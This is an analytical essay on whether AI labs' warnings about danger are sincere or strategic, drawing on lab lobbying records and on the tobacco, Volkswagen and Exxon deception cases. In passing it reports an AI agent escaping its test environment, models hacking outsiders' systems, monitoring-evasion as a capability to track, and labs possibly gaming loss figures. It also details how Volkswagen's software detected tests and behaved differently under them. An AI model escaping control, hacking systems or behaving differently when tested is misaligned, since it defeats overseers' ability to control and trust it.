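The two claims, and the simpler view that the labs mean what they say, lead to different expectations.

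| | Private statements | Timing of warnings | Positions on bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Calmer than public ones | Around launches and share sales | Against anything that delays a product |
| Bid for favourable rules | Talk of burdening rivals | When lawmakers are writing rules | For costly rules, against exemptions for small firms |
| Sincere | As worried as public ones | Also when there is nothing to sell | For rules that bind the lab itself |

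### Warnings before there was a product

Several founders were warning about AI before they had AI products to sell. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". In early 2015, while running a start-up investment firm, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, about five years before Anthropic was founded. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote that year, would have made a poor advertisement because it is a technical paper whose main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase.

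This is good evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger to sell ChatGPT or Claude, but it doesn't show that they never found a commercial use for it. Altman was already trying to recruit Musk by May 2015, so even his early warnings had an audience he wanted to impress. He also called for regulation in 2015, and wrote that ideally it would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". That is consistent both with sincere concern and with expecting the rules to favor him.

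### The extinction statement

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, were not selling models and also signed the statement.

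The timing fits the claim that labs warn of danger as a lobbying strategy. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. But in a post published between the two events, OpenAI proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. The burden would have fallen on the next company to approach the frontier rather than on small start-ups. This is still consistent with a weaker claim, that the labs wanted protection from a few well-funded challengers.

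OpenAI was less alarming when it discussed rules for its existing products. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3, then its leading language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, and it lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. This is consistent with its warnings if OpenAI thought that only later models would be dangerous. It is also what one would expect from a company that likes to talk about danger in general but dislikes having to comply with regulations.

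Meta's leaders didn't sign the statement, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed such fears. If warnings sold products, Meta had as much reason to issue them as any other lab. But Meta was giving its models away, so it had more to lose from strict rules on who may publish a model.

### Positions on state laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and submit to audits, and it would have let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said that such safety rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply. Newsom vetoed the bill.

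The bill did not fit Andreessen's account well, because its cost threshold exempted most start-ups. Critics replied that it would still have hurt small developers who build on free models, since Meta might have stopped releasing such models. But if the large labs had wanted such a barrier, they could have supported this bill, and most of them opposed it.

In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. OpenAI did not endorse it. While Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was working for the bill, a sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to his home. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was directing or funding its critics.

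Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence of sincerity, but the company gave up fairly little by offering it. It said the law would formalise what it and other leading labs already did, so rivals that did less would have to change more. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which again spares small firms. The law may bind Anthropic less than it seemed to, since it covers only models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's disclosures. Only evidence from 2025 could show that anyone at Anthropic had counted on this.

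OpenAI acted more clearly in its own interest in 2026, when it backed SB 3444 in Illinois. According to Platformer, the bill would shield a developer from liability for serious harm caused with its models if it had not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally" and had agreed to publish safety reports. A company that privately did not believe in catastrophe would have less reason to want such protection. But lawyers routinely guard against unlikely disasters, and a company that sincerely feared harming people might be expected to accept responsibility for doing so.

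Two months after that column appeared, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as a "reverse federalism" that would write state laws into federal law, including SB 53, which OpenAI had declined to endorse a year earlier. According to Fortune (2026), critics of an earlier OpenAI policy paper had called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Calvin considered that paper a real improvement but pointed to the super PAC that OpenAI's president was funding. People have therefore accused OpenAI both of wanting rules that crush its rivals and of wanting no real rules. Its record on the bills it faced gives more support to the second accusation.

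### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had a better reputation among safety advocates until 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

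Advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least burdensome audits. The court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Calvin noticed that the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

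Anthropic's answers changed over the following weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said the draft represented the framework the company had been promoting since June, and called its contents "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and Anthropic would revise it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. On 7 December he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself, and that his team had gone beyond its task.

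His last explanation, that staff exceeded their instructions, is mundane and plausible in a company growing as fast as Anthropic. But it also suits a chief executive who would rather look inattentive than hypocritical, and it fits poorly with the spokesperson's first statement.

The draft is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted rules only large firms could meet, because a small rival could easily afford cheap audits by self-certified evaluators. The draft fits better with a company trying to protect itself from the government, which had clashed with Anthropic that year over military uses of its models. Hashim reads it this way and quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government can't enforce rules against everyone. A company can have that fear and still believe that AI is dangerous.

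### Proposals for shared limits

In late November 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text, measured before the later stages of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

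On 30 November Altman and Brockman asked every frontier lab to accept such limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They also revealed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its test environment.

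Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss figures, said he was eager to collaborate, and listed three drawbacks of loss as a limit:

1. It misses what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's index of general capability gives them 127 and 142.5.
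2. Labs could cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model weaker.
3. Labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Because of the first drawback, a limit on loss could stop the wrong model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, points out that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score (137 versus 149), so the limit would catch GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan would also track models' capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

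If the warnings are sincere, both companies are frightened by what their models can do and are looking for a way to slow down together. OpenAI's pause and Kaplan's willingness to release sensitive data support this reading. So do his objections, since he asks for more measurements and for evaluators who work inside the labs.

The commercial reading also has some support. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), thinks the proposal is a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". Both labs also got some publicity from their charts. Pachocki's included an unreleased model, and Kaplan's included three, the latest well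 ahead of anything Anthropic was selling. Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks before.

The antitrust reading is that rivals who agree not to improve their products are behaving like a cartel. They could all spend less on training while customers waited longer for better models. US law restricts such agreements, which may be why Kaplan describes labs adopting common limits "individually" and why OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. However, a cartel has to catch members who cheat, and each lab measures loss on its own private code, so no lab can check another's figure or even compare it with its own. The current proposals would therefore work poorly both as a cartel and as a safety agreement. If the labs accept outside checks, the sincere reading will become more likely, but the antitrust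 worry will remain because the same checks would help a cartel.

### What the staff believe

Many lab employees seem at least as worried as their employers' public statements, though they would presumably be calmer if the warnings were only advertising. *AI* (Parekh 2026) relays an Axios article, based on more than two dozen sources, which reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely, and that some question whether to train new ones at all. Such doubts are unhelpful to a company that wants to sell those models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had also signed an open letter that summer, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Many of them presumably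 own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Still, employees can sincerely believe a message that their leaders spread for other reasons, so the staff's fears are weaker evidence about the motives of Altman or Amodei.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the fears are nonsense, which makes his view of the labs' sincerity useful evidence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that OpenAI's hacking tests were reckless. He suspects that OpenAI's wish to sell shares may have played a part. Yet the more he talks to people connected with the labs, the more he believes that they are truly committed to these ideas.

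### A sincere belief that also pays

One executive can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, although Andreessen treated them as different people. A leader who believes that AI is dangerous can still choose to mention the danger when this helps the company and play it down when it doesn't.

Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the claim that labs use fear as advertising. After incidents in which its models had hacked outsiders' systems, the company told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the models had bad goals. It later retreated from that statement. A company that used fear as advertising could have emphasized the danger. Anthropic's explanation may have been honest, but it was also the one least likely to alarm a regulator. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint,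 that labs were keeping what they knew about risks from the public (Burga (2024), *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

Amodei argues that Anthropic has often acted on its beliefs at its own expense. In a reply to Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he lists the company's support for SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons and other choices that he says cost it money. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and doesn't think any of the choices were nefarious schemes, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, because a company that cared only about sales would have less reason to make them. But they can't rule out a long-term calculation that a reputation for safety is worth more than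 the lost revenue.

A worried scientist and a shrewd marketer would both be happy to sign the extinction statement or publish a loss chart that shows a lab's best model, so neither act shows whether a lab's warnings are sincere or strategic. The founders' early warnings count against the idea that they made the danger up. The labs' record on bills counts against the idea that they mainly want expensive rules, because they have more often tried to weaken or avoid such rules. An internal message about the purpose of a particular warning would be stronger evidence, but nobody has yet published one in which executives plan a warning to raise sales or burden small competitors. For most labs that absence means little, because few of their messages are public.

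## When does the heuristic fail?

Past cases of corporate deception can help show when it is unsafe to prefer mundane explanations. For decades, outsiders couldn't see the tobacco companies' internal messages, just as they can't see those of AI labs now. The companies publicly denied that anyone had proved smoking caused cancer, and people who assumed the executives were honestly unsure were wrong. People who believed Volkswagen's explanations for its diesel cars' high emissions were also wrong. In both cases, the companies' own records later proved that they had deceived the public deliberately.

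### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of almost all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to the 15th and TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* to the 14th. Both may be right, since according to *Fake News*, an online history of disinformation, the executives met on the 14th and then met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton on the 15th.

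The tobacco companies agreed not to compete over health. According to a planning memo quoted in the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), none of them would claim that a filter or a special tobacco made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a note in an archive of industry documents, gives the advertisement's intended audience as 43 million Americans. For more than forty years afterwards, the industry maintained that the link between smoking and cancer was an open question.

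A charitable observer could have defended the tobacco companies fairly well in 1954. The research was recent, and much of the publicity concerned experiments on mice. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, still disputed later in the decade that smoking caused cancer. People are also slow to believe that their own product kills its customers. And the companies had promised to pay for more research.

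One clue, however, suggested that the companies weren't simply competing for worried smokers. Competition would have given at least one of them a good reason to advertise its cigarettes as safer. Their agreement removed that pressure, just as an agreement between the two labs in the testing game would. But the clue became harder to see once the companies began promoting low-tar brands to smokers concerned about their health.

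The charitable explanation became less plausible as the tobacco companies learned more. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he had never talked to a colleague there who said smoking didn't cause disease. In 1971 the company's president, Joseph Cullman, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. A memo from the files of another company, Brown & Williamson, included the line "Doubt is our product". A public relations executive at the industry's trade association warned its president that someone might find they were "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

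The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had taken part in a decades-long scheme to deceive the public. But she also found that the government had failed to prove that they had deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

On appeal, the companies argued that Kessler had pieced together an intent to defraud from facts known to different employees, without finding that any one person had it. The D.C. Circuit also doubted that a company can intend something that none of its people intends. But it held that a court may infer an executive's intent when the company's research keeps reaching a conclusion, internal memos accept it, and the executive then publicly denies it. Altria Group, Philip Morris's parent company, asked the Supreme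 Court to review the point in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), but the Court declined.

It is hard to say how much harm charity towards the companies did. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Many would have smoked anyway, and the companies' lawyers argued that the public had known the risks all along. But if greater distrust had prevented only 1% of those deaths, it would have saved 200,000 people. The legal remedy came late and was fairly mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described Kessler's sanctions as minor, and the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes that the corrective statements she ordered did not run until 2017 and 2018.

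### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's fraud began as a way to meet a commercial target. The company wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were becoming much stricter. In a 2017 statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that senior engineers had realised they couldn't design an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. Their staff wrote software to cheat the emissions test instead.

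American regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published sequence of speeds. The software worked in three steps:

1. It checked whether the car was following that sequence.
2. If so, it ran the emissions controls fully, and the car passed.
3. If not, it weakened the controls, and the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' Volkswagen cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving these cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start cars in road mode and to check whether the steering wheel was turning, because drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

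Many people had a chance to stop this. Engineers objected in 2006, but the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand let the project continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. His successor approved it after another argument in 2007. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software. Shortly before the company confessed in 2015, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi began deleting thousands of files. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, according to the Department of Justice.

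It is less clear how far up the company the knowledge went. All six supervisors in the statement of facts ranked below the Management Board, though one oversaw about 10,000 employees. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, has denied wrongdoing. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in 2025, but their appeals are pending. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reports that the last major trial opened on 24 November 2026, with six more defendants and hearings planned until December 2028. Earlier that month, Brahmann (2026) wrote in *VW-Dieselskandal* that the question of responsibility remained unresolved. The evidence therefore proves that senior engineers had a plan and hid it for nine years, but it does not yet prove that the leaders of the whole company shared that plan.

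A charitable observer could easily have excused Volkswagen in early 2014. Researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on the road, and two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Road tests often give worse results than laboratory tests, and the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems. But Volkswagen's supervisors had decided to hide the software that cheated the laboratory tests while appearing to cooperate. Accepting the company's explanations meant leaving the cars on sale for another year and a half. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States since 2008. Most of the affected cars were in other countries, and German prosecutors put the worldwide total at more than nine million.

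Neither scheme required a genius. The tobacco companies repeated for forty years that more research was needed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that may have damaged the company's own cars, and researchers with three vehicles and portable equipment found the discrepancy. Nobody at the 2006 meeting seems to have had an exit plan beyond not getting caught. The supervisors were malicious but inept, and an observer who dismissed the accusation because the plan was too stupid for such a capable company would have been wrong.

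### Exxon

Exxon is a harder case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened afterwards. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, close to the actual rate. Yet in public the company stressed how little anyone knew, as in a 2000 newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

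This resembles the tobacco case, in which a company's executives promoted a different conclusion from the one its researchers had reached. In 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, had told the company's top managers that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate.

ExxonMobil replied in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It has accused critics of presenting honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also cited a New York judge who praised its staff's diligence when he cleared the company of fraud in 2019. But that case was about whether Exxon had misled investors over the costs of future climate regulation, so the judge did not decide whether it had misled the public about the science.

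A better defence of Exxon is that its scientists published much of their work in journals and made forecasts similar to those of academic and government scientists, so the company wasn't hiding a discovery that nobody else had made. Its executives in 2000 were mostly different people from those who heard Black in 1977, and they may have thought the forecasts were reasonable on average but too uncertain to justify expensive laws. It's also possible that the company's scientists and public relations staff, who had different jobs, rarely compared their conclusions.

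That account is weaker for the chief executive, Lee Raymond, who questioned the science in speeches in the 1990s. The most useful evidence would be what he and the people who approved the advertisements had read, and what they told each other about it. The accurate forecasts show that the company could have known better, but not that these people believed the opposite of what they said.

### When the mundane explanation should lose its head start

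The two proved cases suggest five conditions under which observers should stop favouring the mundane explanation. Neither case meets all five perfectly.

| Condition | Tobacco | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Few people need to know | No, scientists and executives at several companies knew | Partly, dozens of engineers and managers knew |
| A small group is in control | Yes, company presidents agreed on a common position | Yes, a few supervisors controlled engine development |
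| Errors keep favouring the firm | Yes, the doubts always favoured smoking | Yes, each wrong explanation helped to keep the cars on sale |
| The conduct continues after warnings | Yes, for decades | Yes, for nine years |
| The firm gains from seeming confused | Yes, an "open question" delayed action | Yes, technical puzzles bought time |

A large number of insiders doesn't rule out a plan, though a small group can keep a secret more easily. The tobacco companies kept denying that smoking was harmful even though many of their employees knew better. Those employees had careers to protect, and outsiders didn't have the documents.

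Control by a few people matters because it leaves less room for internal politics. A few people can also control a single department, as they did at Volkswagen, while the company as a whole remains disorganised.

A run of errors in a firm's favour is good evidence against pure accident but much weaker evidence against incentives as the explanation. If a company's mistakes were random and equally likely to help or hurt it, the chance that eight in a row would help it would be 1 in 256. But companies look harder for the mistakes that hurt them. If a firm makes ten mistakes that help it and ten that hurt it, then corrects nine of the harmful ones and only one of the helpful ones, nine of the ten remaining mistakes will be in its favour, although nobody planned any of them.

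A company's response to a warning is more informative than its behaviour beforehand, when it may have missed the error. After Volkswagen's engineers explained the software to their supervisors, error could no longer explain why the cars went on sale. Inertia could have explained a short delay in removing the software, but not the decision to make it better at recognising emissions tests. Outsiders should likewise pay attention when an AI lab adjusts a practice to get round an objection, as OpenAI did when a former employee refused to sign its exit agreement.

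The last condition applies when confusion is a useful excuse. A firm is unlikely to fake incompetence if seeming incompetent loses it money, but it may benefit a great deal from doing so if it faces a fraud charge, because prosecutors usually have to prove that somebody meant to deceive.

Frontier AI labs often meet the first two conditions. A handful of executives can decide what a company reveals about a model's dangers, and at Meta one man controls the votes. The evidence on the other three varies by case. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days of complaints rather than continuing after a warning. Several revisions to Anthropic's safety policy reduced the company's burdens, but others added outside oversight, so not all of them favoured the company. Meeting some of the conditions doesn't make any lab guilty, but it is a reason to start with a more open mind, especially since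 corporate fraud is not rare.

### Not wanting to know

A plan can also look like a muddle because the people in charge have arranged not to know things. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance, and describes it in *The Unknowers* (2019) as a way for powerful people and institutions to avoid liability. They may avoid knowledge so they can deny having had it, or exploit gaps in what other people know.

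An executive might tell staff that a model must be ready by June and show irritation whenever somebody mentions a failed safety test. Without being ordered to hide anything, staff would learn to report failures by phone or not at all, and the team that tests for the worst dangers would get a smaller budget. If the model later caused harm, investigators would find scattered warnings, departments that didn't talk to each other and an executive who truthfully says he never saw the results. They would find much the same after an honest failure of communication.

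The tobacco companies did something similar with secondhand smoke. Their internal documents show that they considered research on it sensitive, partly because their own studies might produce unfavourable results. They coordinated the work through a centre that they created and jointly funded, but that appeared independent. In September 2015, an in-house lawyer at Volkswagen advised employees to keep new data on USB drives and, if necessary, to save only final versions on the company's system.

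Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi until 2018, described this state of mind to a Munich court in 2023. He admitted that he had not known for certain that cars contained illegal software, but had realised it was possible and accepted the risk. The court gave him a suspended sentence for letting sales continue after the scandal broke.

American law has a similar idea, wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness isn't enough. This standard is helpful for judging companies because without it, critics could treat every gap in an executive's knowledge as sinister. Chief executives of large companies can't read everything, and a manager who cuts a testing budget may only be short of money.

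AI labs have reasons to avoid some knowledge. Anthropic's old pause commitment gave it a reason to avoid finding out that a model was dangerous, but that is not evidence that anyone there did so. To show strategic ignorance, a critic would need something like a message telling staff not to run a test, or a test that the lab dropped just as the results turned bad.

### Were AI safety researchers too charitable?

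Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, believes people in his field gave the labs' leaders the benefit of the doubt for far too long. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, helped the labs build more powerful systems in the name of safety. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as safety research and then became an important part of building chatbots.

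Ngo blames the failure to challenge this on an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a strong norm of charity that led researchers to treat disagreements as honest mistakes. Together, these stopped people from saying openly who was deceiving themselves and who was lying. He thinks Altman benefited most, and Amodei to a lesser extent.

Ngo's main example is an argument he heard from Altman in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on AI methods now would reduce the danger of a sudden jump in ability later. If computing hardware piled up while methods lagged, a breakthrough could use all of it at once. Ngo took the argument seriously until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. His suspicion is reasonable, but Altman could also have believed the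 argument weakly and dropped it when more chips became attractive.

Ngo's account of himself suggests that charity was only part of the problem. He admits that he joined OpenAI largely for its prestige and closeness to power. He also once downvoted a forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. Someone who keeps quiet out of fear or ambition isn't following a rule about charitable explanations, so abandoning the rule wouldn't lead him to speak up.

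His argument also counts more against Hanlon's razor than against "never attribute to evil genius". He mostly describes people who talked themselves into whatever brought them money, status or influence. He even treats Amodei's decision to publish an influential paper on how models improve with scale as evidence that Amodei wasn't following a coherent plan. One commenter on the essay, who disagreed with parts of it, described how incentives gradually change people's beliefs until profitable work seems harmless or even helpful. Someone could accept all of this and distrust the labs' leaders without believing in a hidden plan.

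Suspicion causes errors too. In his essay, Ngo originally used the same paper to accuse Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even research that would obviously speed up AI, but he later withdrew the accusation because of new evidence. Labs can be just as suspicious of their critics. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind Encode, a small advocacy group, which then had to deal with OpenAI's lawyers. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

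Losing cooperation may do more harm. If outside researchers treat everyone at a lab as dishonest, the lab has less reason to show them its models or listen to them, and sympathetic employees may become defensive. Those employees can be valuable allies, as the pressure on Brockman over his political donations suggests. Ngo himself argues that criticising one's own employer is some of the best evidence of integrity, and there would be fewer such critics if everyone who cared about safety refused to join a lab.

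Suspicion between labs can even cause the behaviour they suspect. In the version of the testing game with two stable outcomes, a lab that sees a 70% chance that its rival will test for a long time has an expected payoff of 2.4 from long testing and 2.35 from brief testing, so it tests for a long time. If rumours lower its estimate to 60%, the payoffs become 2.2 and 2.3, so it tests briefly. Its rival then has a good reason to do the same, even if it hadn't planned to.

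Observers can reduce these harms by checking a company's explanation before accusing it. California's air regulator did this with Volkswagen by asking increasingly detailed questions and running its own tests, and American regulators threatened not to approve the next year's cars. By August 2015 Volkswagen was running out of technical excuses, and one of its employees disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently during a test.

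## How can an outsider tell the explanations apart?

Most people who watch AI labs can't test them directly, as California's air regulator could test Volkswagen's cars. They must work from dates, public statements and the occasional leaked document. Political scientists have a similar problem when they study the causes of a war, and many use a method called process tracing. This means taking a single case, working out what evidence each explanation would lead us to expect, and then looking for it.

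### Four tests

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges evidence by two standards, certainty and uniqueness. Certainty is how sure we can be that the evidence would exist if the explanation were true. Uniqueness is how hard it would be for anything else to produce the same evidence. Together they give four tests.

| Test | Certain? | Unique? | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
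|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Yes | No | It remains possible | It is ruled out |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | It is nearly proved | It is slightly weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | It is proved and its rivals are ruled out | It is ruled out |
| Straw in the wind | No | No | It is slightly stronger | It is slightly weaker |

The simplest hoop test is that a cause must come before its effect. The open letter from Democratic campaign workers can't explain Greg Brockman's retreat from Leading the Future, because the letter came afterwards. Pressure from OpenAI's staff came early enough to pass the test, but that doesn't prove it changed his mind.

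Anthropic's staff wrote in a document that they didn't want their book-scanning project to be known. This is nearly conclusive evidence of intent, because it is hard to explain unless somebody wanted to hide the project. But a company can easily hide a project without writing that down, so the absence of such a document would have proved little.

Van Evera's example of a doubly decisive test is a security camera that films bank robbers' faces, which can show that a suspect is guilty or innocent. Companies rarely provide evidence this decisive. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars comes close, because anyone with the complete code could see whether it weakened the emissions controls outside the official test, though not which executives knew.

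Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4, and the timing is a typical straw in the wind. This timing is somewhat more likely if the release was the reason for the change, but a company might also revise its rules before a launch simply to have them in order. Van Evera regrets that most predictions researchers test are this weak.

The same evidence can belong in different rows of the table, depending on what the observer assumes. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer has an unusual surgical knife. If he could have had no innocent use for the knife, it nearly proves that he meant to injure the horse. If the knife is just a little odd, it is only weak evidence, a "straw in the wind". Historians disagree in the same way about Kaiser Wilhelm II's warlike meeting with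 his military leaders in December 1912. Some consider it proof that Germany's elite was plotting a major war, while critics reply that the Kaiser often said things he didn't mean. Readers of Brockman's private journal have to make a similar judgement.

Missing evidence causes similar disputes. Some historians think that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines, but no such plot appears in the leaders' diaries, letters or official archives. Whether this refutes the theory depends on how sure we are that conspirators would have left a record. Van Evera points out that historians agree Hitler ordered the Holocaust, although they have no written order from him.

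### An invented case in odds

The four tests don't show how to combine several pieces of evidence, especially when they point in different directions. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, does. In its simplest form it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

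Suppose a lab weakens a safety rule. Either its leaders had long planned to do so, or pressure from competitors changed their minds. Before looking at the evidence, we think pressure is four times as likely, so the odds of a plan are 1 to 4, or 20%. Then two pieces of evidence appear:

1. A memo written well before the change states the aim of weakening the rule. We judge such a memo ten times likelier under a plan, so the odds become 10 to 4, or 71%.
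2. A rival lab weakened its own rule in the same week. We judge this twice as likely under pressure, so the odds become 5 to 4, or 56%.

To choose the ratios, we estimate how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. We might expect to see such a memo in 40% of cases with a plan and in 4% of cases without one, where an employee could have suggested the idea but had no support. Dividing 40% by 4% gives the ratio of 10.

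The absence of a memo is useful evidence against a plan only if outsiders would have had a fair chance of seeing one. With the figures above, the chance of seeing no memo is 60% under a plan and 96% under pressure, so seeing none would lower the probability of a plan from 20% to about 14%. If the lab were so secretive that outsiders saw only a tenth as many memos, the chances of seeing one would fall to 4% and 0.4%. Finding a memo would still multiply the odds of a plan by ten, but not finding one would lower the probability only to 19.4%.

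The starting odds make a large difference to the result:

| Probability of a plan at the start | After the memo | After the rival's cut as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 21% |
| 20% | 71% | 56% |
| 50% | 91% | 83% |

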